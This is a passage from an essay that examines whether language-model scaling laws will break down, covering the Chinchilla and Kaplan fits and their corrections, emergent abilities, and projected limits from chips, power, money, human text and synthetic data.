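The optimiser version of the LLM Valley argument holds only if the loss stops falling even when developers build larger models and train them on more text. Researchers have measured how the loss changes with model size and training data since before ChatGPT existed, but they have not agreed on why the resulting scaling laws hold.

### The formula and its history

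Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the formula that most later work starts from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

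Both terms are power laws, so each doubling of model size or training data multiplies the corresponding term by a constant factor. With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters multiplies the model-size term by 0.79, whether the model grows from one billion to two billion parameters or from one trillion to two trillion.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had fitted similar curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, using models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Their formulas had no E. For example, when only model size limits performance, their loss is (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers it by 5%. Taken literally, the formula implies that a big enough model would predict text perfectly. The team knew this was impossible and wrote that the trends must eventually level off.

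The two groups disagreed about how to use additional computing power. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so the same computing power can train a big model briefly or a smaller one for longer. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan's group recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

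Hoffmann's team attributed the discrepancy with Kaplan's results partly to learning rates. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule for all its runs, long enough for about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than a shorter run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length. Kaplan's models were also mostly very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

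Later work found that the choice of which parameters to count also affected the result. Kaplan's team had excluded embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, from its parameter counts, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examined how much this mattered. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reported that counting them raised the fitted α from 0.135 to 0.366. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result by copying the team's batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the output layer out of the count.

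Hoffmann's team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computing power in training as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

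### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the two reducible terms are

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

Together they come to about 0.25, and adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. Now suppose a developer raises both the parameters and the tokens tenfold, then does it again, and again:

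| Parameters | Tokens | Computing power (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss above E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.752 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1.722 |

Each row takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before and yields half as much improvement. On a graph with linear axes, the curve would flatten almost immediately. The scaling law predicts this flattening, though people sometimes treat it as a sign that scaling has stopped working.

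The table also has no row after which the next hundredfold increase suddenly fails to reduce the loss. The loss approaches a floor at E without reaching it. If computing power grew by the same factor every year, the loss above E would shrink by roughly the same percentage every year. A sudden halt would have to come from something outside the formula, such as a shortage of chips or electricity.

About two thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss comes from the data term, which is 0.163. If the developer had no more text to train on, the total loss could never fall below 1.69 + 0.163 ≈ 1.85, however large the model became.

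### Corrections to the fit

The published constants were wrong, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered. The original data were not public, so they recovered 240 usable data points from the coloured dots in one of Hoffmann's figures and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit had two errors. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The program that fitted the formula's five constants had also stopped before reaching the minimum, because the team averaged the errors over its data points instead of adding them up. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other methods, while the new fit gives about 20.

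The correction raises the estimated floor, E, considerably. The new formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, within 2% of the old figure, but only 0.157 of that is above E. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold would reduce the 0.157 to 0.069, for a total loss of 1.89. Although the two formulas give similar losses for Chinchilla, the old one puts the larger model at 1.81, slightly below the lowest loss the new one allows for any model.

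E is hard to estimate because nobody can train an infinitely large model on infinite text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, which made little difference to the constants or the 20-to-1 ratio. But when they shifted every model's count by up to 40 million parameters in either direction, the fitted E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897.

More recent refits question the formula itself. It assumes that the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does, and that growing both together helps more than the formula allows. They added one constant, k:

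L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On the team's own 134 training runs, the change cut the prediction error for the three largest runs from 5.17% to 0.70%. On another collection of runs, the error for the most distant predictions fell only slightly, from 2.46% to 2.31%. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports the same interaction between model size and data.

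Other refits use Hoffmann's own data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a curved surface to the 221 smaller models and predicted the 24 larger ones with an average error of 0.79%, compared with 1.34% for a power law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), flexible regressions also beat the standard formula, though they led to a similar division of the budget between parameters and tokens. These results are reasons to distrust the exact constants, especially far from the data, but none of the refits found that the loss had stopped falling.

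### What a broken scaling law would look like

If the loss above E follows a power law, it forms a straight line against computing power when both axes are logarithmic. A broken scaling law has a bend in the line, where one power law gives way to another. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes such curves with a formula that, for a single bend, is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

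Here x is the resource, y is the loss, a is the loss's floor, and b sets the scale. The exponent is c₀ well before the bend at x = d and c₀ + c₁ well after it, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative, the line becomes shallower after the bend, so adding more of the resource reduces the loss more slowly.

With the corrected constants and the best split between parameters and tokens, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178), so a hundredfold increase in computing power removes 56% of that loss. If the exponent weakened to −0.05, the same increase would remove only 21%, and at zero it would remove none, which would be a stall.

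A bend can be hard to recognize. If the formula omits E or sets it too low, the loss will fall more slowly than predicted as it nears the floor, even if the power law above the floor is intact. The abrupt slowdown that Mircea and colleagues measured also differs from a bend, because it occurs within a single training run.

Kaplan's team expected its scaling laws to break down, because its formula for computing power would eventually predict a lower loss than its formula for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, after roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of computation, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) The team speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

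Training Chinchilla took about 6,800 petaflop/s-days, so developers reached that region in 2022. The contradiction arose mainly because Kaplan's recipe added text slowly. If tokens grow as C^0.26, as in that recipe, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) under the data formula, but the computing formula predicts C^(−0.05). If tokens grow as C^0.5, as Hoffmann recommended, the limit under the data formula becomes C^(−0.048), and the contradiction almost disappears.

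The most direct recent claim of a break comes from Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*. They write that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the law predicts, and they offer an explanation. For each token, they count how many other tokens the model rated as more likely than the correct one. They then split the loss into three parts:

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

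Error-entropy measures how widely the correct token's rank varies, and it falls as the model learns to rank that token first. Self-alignment compares the model's scores with its pattern of errors, and confidence reflects the size of its scores for correct tokens. Across 32 models, only error-entropy fell steadily with model size. It makes up most of the loss in small models but a smaller share as models grow, so total loss would fall more slowly.

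The evidence for the slowdown itself is weaker. Yan and colleagues cite Kaplan's work as support, but Kaplan's team reported no sign of deviation from the trend at large scale. When Yan and colleagues fitted all their models together on Wikipedia text, error-entropy followed a power law only slightly better than the ordinary loss did (R² of 0.86 against 0.84). If Yan and colleagues are right, large models keep getting better at ranking the correct token first, so a slowing loss would understate the models' progress.

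The best public test is evidence for the opposite. The Marin project, an open research community, trained a series of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. That run used 10²³ operations, about 300 times as many as the runs used to make the forecast. The final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the smaller models.

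The accuracy of the forecast depended on how the team made it. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that, for the seven larger Delphi runs, the team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while an ordinary Hoffmann formula fitted to the smaller runs missed by 0.149. The second error is larger than the gain from the first hundredfold increase in the worked example. If a forecast were too optimistic by that much, a reader could easily wrongly conclude that the scaling law had failed.

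Longer extrapolations are even less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, equally good fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Part of this difference came from poor optimization, but in a synthetic example even fits within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

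These studies have found errors in the formula, but they haven't established a break that stops progress. They can't rule one out at the largest scale, because Delphi's biggest run used less computing power than Chinchilla and the leading developers do not publish their own curves.

### From loss to useful ability

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we could not tell what the model can do. Using Hoffmann's published constants, the predicted loss is about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. (With the corrected constants, the difference is about half that.) On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, so Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

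*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when they differ in size, design or tokenizer.

The relation is much less reliable when the data or the test changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or jumped. For one reading-comprehension test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. Results also varied with the experimental set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's.

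Lourie and colleagues reused existing results and note that better measurement might remove some of the irregularity. Still, their finding casts doubt on predictions of ability made directly from a loss curve, including pessimistic ones, since a sudden jump in ability is also a departure from the trend.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, extrapolating from small models is not enough to predict an emergent ability. If such abilities are common, larger models could make large gains that a smooth loss curve does not show, but no one could promise those gains in advance.

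Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests, an argument that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses as the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a task takes several steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability p^k:

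| Probability per step | Average loss per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 12% | about 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 90% |

The probability per step improves gradually, but success on the long task stays practically zero for half the table and then rises sharply. The last two improvements in loss are tiny, yet they turn a model that can't do the long task into one that usually can. Diminishing returns in loss therefore need not mean diminishing returns in the tasks a model can finish. The table illustrates this effect but is not a forecast, because real steps are not independent and models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes.

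The Delphi models show the same pattern. Below about 10²¹ operations, their accuracy on standard tests stays near chance even though the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. The Marin team uses these probabilities to forecast accuracy in larger models.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that finer scores can also be misleading. One such score is the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities, where lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives 70% to option A and 10% to each of the others has a Brier score of 1.02. A model that always gives 25% to each option scores 0.75, which looks like progress, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

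That paper proposes defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. An ability is emergent if models lack it until their loss falls below some threshold. Such thresholds appeared in the paper's experiments even with continuous measures, so the choice of scoring method does not explain every jump.

Part of the dispute is about what "emergent" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears abruptly under a pass-or-fail score but smoothly under a finer one. Someone who needs a working program may care only about the pass-or-fail score, while a forecaster wants the finer one because it gives earlier warning.

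The total loss can also fall smoothly while the loss on individual tokens falls abruptly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks the loss down by token and links the smooth overall curve to models learning different tokens at different points. Kaplan's team had made a similar comparison with economic growth, which looks smooth in total even though the particular inventions behind it can't be seen in that total.

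### Does the floor limit ability?

Much of the unpredictability in text is not due to missing skills, so E is not a ceiling on ability. For example, no amount of intelligence would let a model reliably guess the name a novelist gives a new character. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to every text in the collection, which would raise the loss and its floor by the same constant without making a model any less capable. They suggested that what matters is the distance between the loss and its floor, and that even a small decrease in this distance might represent a large gain in quality.

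An ideal predictor would also have to do things that people can't. To assign the best possible probabilities to the results section of a physics paper, it would need to infer as much about the results as the description of the experiment allows. Most authors report results they obtained in a laboratory, which is easier than predicting them.

A sceptic can answer that E gives no information about abilities that leave little trace in text, and that an ideal predictor of human writing would reproduce people's mistakes as accurately as their insights. Both are fair objections to next-word prediction as a goal, but developers no longer train models on that goal alone.

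## Can computing power, data and efficiency keep growing?

A scaling law predicts loss from the inputs to training, so the pace of progress depends on how fast those inputs grow. With the corrected constants, a developer whose training compute grows fivefold every year removes about 25% of the loss above the floor each year. If compute grows by only 50% a year, that falls to 7%. Progress could therefore slow even if the scaling law still holds, because chips, money or text have become harder to get.

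### Training runs and chips

The largest known training run was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The supply of chips grows more slowly. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would double every year. A run that needed 1% of them today would need all of them in under seven years.

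Developers have outpaced the supply partly by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and this source of growth has a natural end. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and has to use the methods and chips available on the day the run starts. Starting earlier allows a longer run, T, but with worse methods and chips. If those improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done is proportional to

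T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. If methods and chips together improve threefold a year, the best length is about eleven months. If they improve tenfold, it is just over five months. Epoch AI thinks that an end to lengthening could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. Without that third, fivefold growth becomes roughly threefold, unless developers make up for it with more chips.

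They could also take a larger share of the chips that exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. That leaves room for at least one more doubling of their compute if they can outbid everybody else.

The bottleneck in chip production changes from year to year. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Factory capacity is a longer-term constraint because chip factories take years to build. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* guessed that about 15% of factory capacity went to AI chips. That share could double fewer than three times before AI chips took up nearly all capacity. Redwood Research expected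 compute growth to slow by around 2029 and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

Better chips let the same factories produce more computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, more than the 1.7 million or so that Epoch AI had earlier estimated for all of OpenAI's data centres. The supply is very uneven, though. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

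### Electricity

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, although this trend rests on only ten observations. Electricity use grows more slowly because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Even if chips became 40% more efficient every year, the largest site's power demand would still grow about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would need 31 gigawatts after four years, which few grids could supply in one place.

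Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared the limits from power, chips, data and communication delays, and found that power was the tightest. They thought that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If runs grew fivefold a year from then, they would reach that size in early 2029. If Sevilla and colleagues are right, there is enough electricity for runs to keep growing at the historical rate for several more years, but not for another decade.

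### Money

Most of the money for data centres comes from a few very large cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that their capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The method had been accurate in the short run, forecasting $155.1 billion for the first quarter when the actual figure was $156.1 billion. Spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, growing about 60% a year.

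The developers' own spending is rising much faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

If Anthropic's bill kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in 2029. The last figure is more than twice what all the large cloud companies together may invest in 2027. Spending growth therefore has to slow before late 2029, even if AI is a great commercial success and even without a shortage or a financial crisis.

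A financial crisis could slow growth sooner, because investors can change their minds in a week, while a power station takes years to build. Some AI financing is also circular, as when a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products, so if one gets into trouble, the other does too.

Even so, a crash would mainly stop purchases of new chips. Developers or their creditors would still have the old ones, and researchers could keep using them. The cloud companies' spending plans should also be treated with some caution as forecasts, because companies that announce enormous budgets are also telling shareholders that they expect enormous demand.

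### Kaplan's statement on efficiency

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

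backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A commenter points out that "most" allows exceptions and that the largest Claude models may well have used more.

Kaplan also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, and a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. Loss fell by 0.034 in the first two years, from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell by another 0.054 in the next 21 months, to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237.

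OpenAI's curve has steepened even more. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Training on more code improves a model's results on this text without necessarily improving it as much at other things, so the change may exaggerate general progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that indicators of overall capability did not speed up as much. Still, pretraining loss has been falling faster at two leading companies, and it was the measure that was supposed to be flattening.

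Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But according to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument. Several American laws set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, and since June 2026 the company has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The disclosure supports its case that the present threshold misses capable models. This interest may have affected which facts Anthropic chose to publish, but it is only a weak reason to doubt them.

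### What slower compute growth would do

Language models improve through more efficient training methods as well as more computing power, but many people who predict a stall consider only the limits on chips and money. Doubling efficiency should lower the loss about as much as doubling computing power, so the two growth rates multiply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, that makes a thirtyfold annual increase in effective compute, which under the scaling law removes about 45% of the loss above the floor each year. If training runs stopped growing, efficiency gains alone would still remove about 27% a year, so progress would slow a lot but not stall.

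The calculation assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, halving the compute for experiments slows software progress by about 27%. If that compute stops growing, software still becomes more efficient at a constant speed. The equation leaves out the possibility that good ideas become harder to find, which could stop these gains.

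Some efficiency gains may also depend on scale. A new design might save almost nothing in a small training run and nine tenths of the computing power in a huge one. The saving would then grow only as long as the runs do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of changes like this could account for much of the measured improvement. If so, a limit on the size of training runs would slow efficiency gains as well as growth in computing power, and the 27% above is too high.

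Estimates of how fast efficiency improves also vary widely. The older standard figure is threefold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold. The higher figures measure how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls, not how quickly the best models improve. Catching up is easier partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. If the strongest models stopped improving, others would soon catch up with them, so the higher figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a stall.

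### The Patel–Han experiment

"Algorithmic progress" often means everything that lowers the computing power needed for a given level of performance, including better training text. If most of this progress comes from better text, efficiency might stop improving when good text runs out.

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, tried to separate the two in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The oldest were GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest were OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick useful pages from a far larger scrape of the web.

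They then trained new models with combinations of recipes and collections, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They worked out how much less computing power a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

At the largest budget, better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two effects seemed mostly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

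The two savings did not multiply, however. If they were independent, savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would combine to 44-fold. The measured improvement from using both was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. That yearly rate is also about half the standard threefold rate, so the experiment missed much of whatever made the leading models more efficient.

Its small scale is the most likely reason. The largest computing budget was ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many design improvements also show no benefit in small runs because they are meant to keep large runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Patel and Han think such improvements were the main contribution of model research in the period.

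The choice of tests mattered too. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that adds patents, court opinions and computer code to ordinary web pages, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. This is unsurprising because the tests were written in the plain English of the web, and a programming test might have reversed the order. The experiment is good evidence that data can matter more than design in small models, but it provides little evidence about which matters more at Anthropic or OpenAI.

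Most of the collections were selected from the same scrape, Common Crawl, and better selection from a fixed stock must eventually stop producing gains. In a later podcast, Patel attributed the improvement in public collections to synthetic data as well as filtering, but the experiment did not test how far synthetic data can extend the stock.

### How much text is left?

In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate of the usable stock of public text written by people, about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. A forum user who shared Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* gives similar dates, 2028 to 2031, and expects progress to slow then.

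How soon text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. But Patel and Han write that leading models use up to 100 times that ratio. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same run would need about 180 trillion tokens, or 60% of the stock.

A developer who ran short of text could therefore go back to larger models and train them on less of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 50 times as large as Grok 4's. The model would have 15 trillion parameters and be expensive to run, so a shortage of text would first show up as higher costs.

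Developers can also train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what repetition is worth. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth about as much as

U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, which is nearly as good as having four times as much. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their 300 trillion tokens, so it doesn't postpone their dates any further. It does make heavy filtering less attractive. A developer who keeps only the best hundredth of the web has to repeat it dozens of times, and by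 then most of the benefit has gone.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic data is text that models write for other models to learn from. A model can rewrite a badly written page as a clear explanation, or attempt thousands of mathematics problems so that the developer can keep the solutions that pass a check. The checked solutions add information that the original text lacked, because checking removes the model's mistakes. Producing synthetic data requires computing power rather than human writers, so using it to make up for a shortage of text increases the demand for computing power.

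The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, and unusual material disappeared from their output first.

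To see why, suppose you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. Each fitted curve's variance is on average 1% smaller than that of the curve before it, because a sample tends to lie slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. After 100 generations, the average variance is 37% of the original. Rare values disappear even sooner. Something that happens once in a thousand draws will be missing from about 90% of samples of 100, and a model can't reproduce it if it was missing from the training data.

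This happens because each generation sees only the output of the previous one. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in the mix, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For a linear model they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the new data joins the old, the error after k generations is

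(error of the first model) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65 times the first error. They saw the same difference in experiments with small language models.

Developers are in the second position, since they still have the web pages they collected before ChatGPT and have every reason to check and filter what their models write. Collapse is a real danger for someone who trains carelessly on a web full of machine-written text, but it is not a good reason to expect the whole field to stall. But avoiding collapse only means that synthetic data does no serious harm. The proof does not show whether such data can replace hundreds of trillions of tokens of new human writing. Patel and Han think pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

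### When the limits might bind

Most of the estimated dates fall between 2027 and 2032, and each marks when growth in one input would slow, not stop. Developers may also slow down on purpose. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A pause like this would slow scaling for a while even if every input were plentiful.

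| Input | Latest level | Growth | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5× a year | Slower after 2027, when longer runs stop helping (Epoch AI) |
| AI chips | Broadcom's TPUs alone: 2 million H100 equivalents in one quarter | 2.5× a year in computing power sold | Factory capacity or investment, around 2029 (Redwood Research) |
| Electricity | One gigawatt as an example of a large site | About 2.4× a year at the largest site, if chips become 40% more efficient | Runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
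| Cloud companies' capital spending | $770 billion projected for 2026 | About 1.6× a year | No fixed date; depends on profits and lenders |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | Close to $40 billion a year | 4× a year | Growth has to slow before 2029 |
| Public human text | About 300 trillion usable tokens | Very slow compared with demand | 2026 to 2032 (Villalobos and colleagues) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Most 2026 Claude models under 10²⁶ operations | 3× to 6× a year, very uncertain | Unknown; partly depends on compute and data |

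## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

At the end of 2024, many people in the industry thought that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Willison (2024), summarizing an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, wrote that no big laboratory had made a convincing leap beyond GPT-4, and that people now hoped for progress from inference scaling. OpenAI then released GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pretraining as its predecessor, and soon retired it. In April 2025, the machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov concluded that making models larger no longer helped unless developers also used reinforcement learning to train them to reason (quoted in Willison, 2025).

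During 2025, most of the visible progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and from letting models reason for longer, though pretraining has since picked up again, as pretraining losses at Anthropic and OpenAI show. According to the optimiser version of the LLM Valley argument, neither reinforcement learning nor longer reasoning can make up for pretraining that is stuck in a local optimum.

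### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a model has three ways of approaching a mathematics problem. It uses algebra 20% of the time and geometry 5%, and both give the right answer. The other 75% of the time it takes a shortcut that gives a wrong answer, so it succeeds on 25% of attempts.

The model first writes a group of answers to the problem, say eight. Two of them use algebra and six take the shortcut. A program then compares only the final answers, not the reasoning, with the known solution. It gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. For programming exercises, the program runs the code against a set of tests instead.

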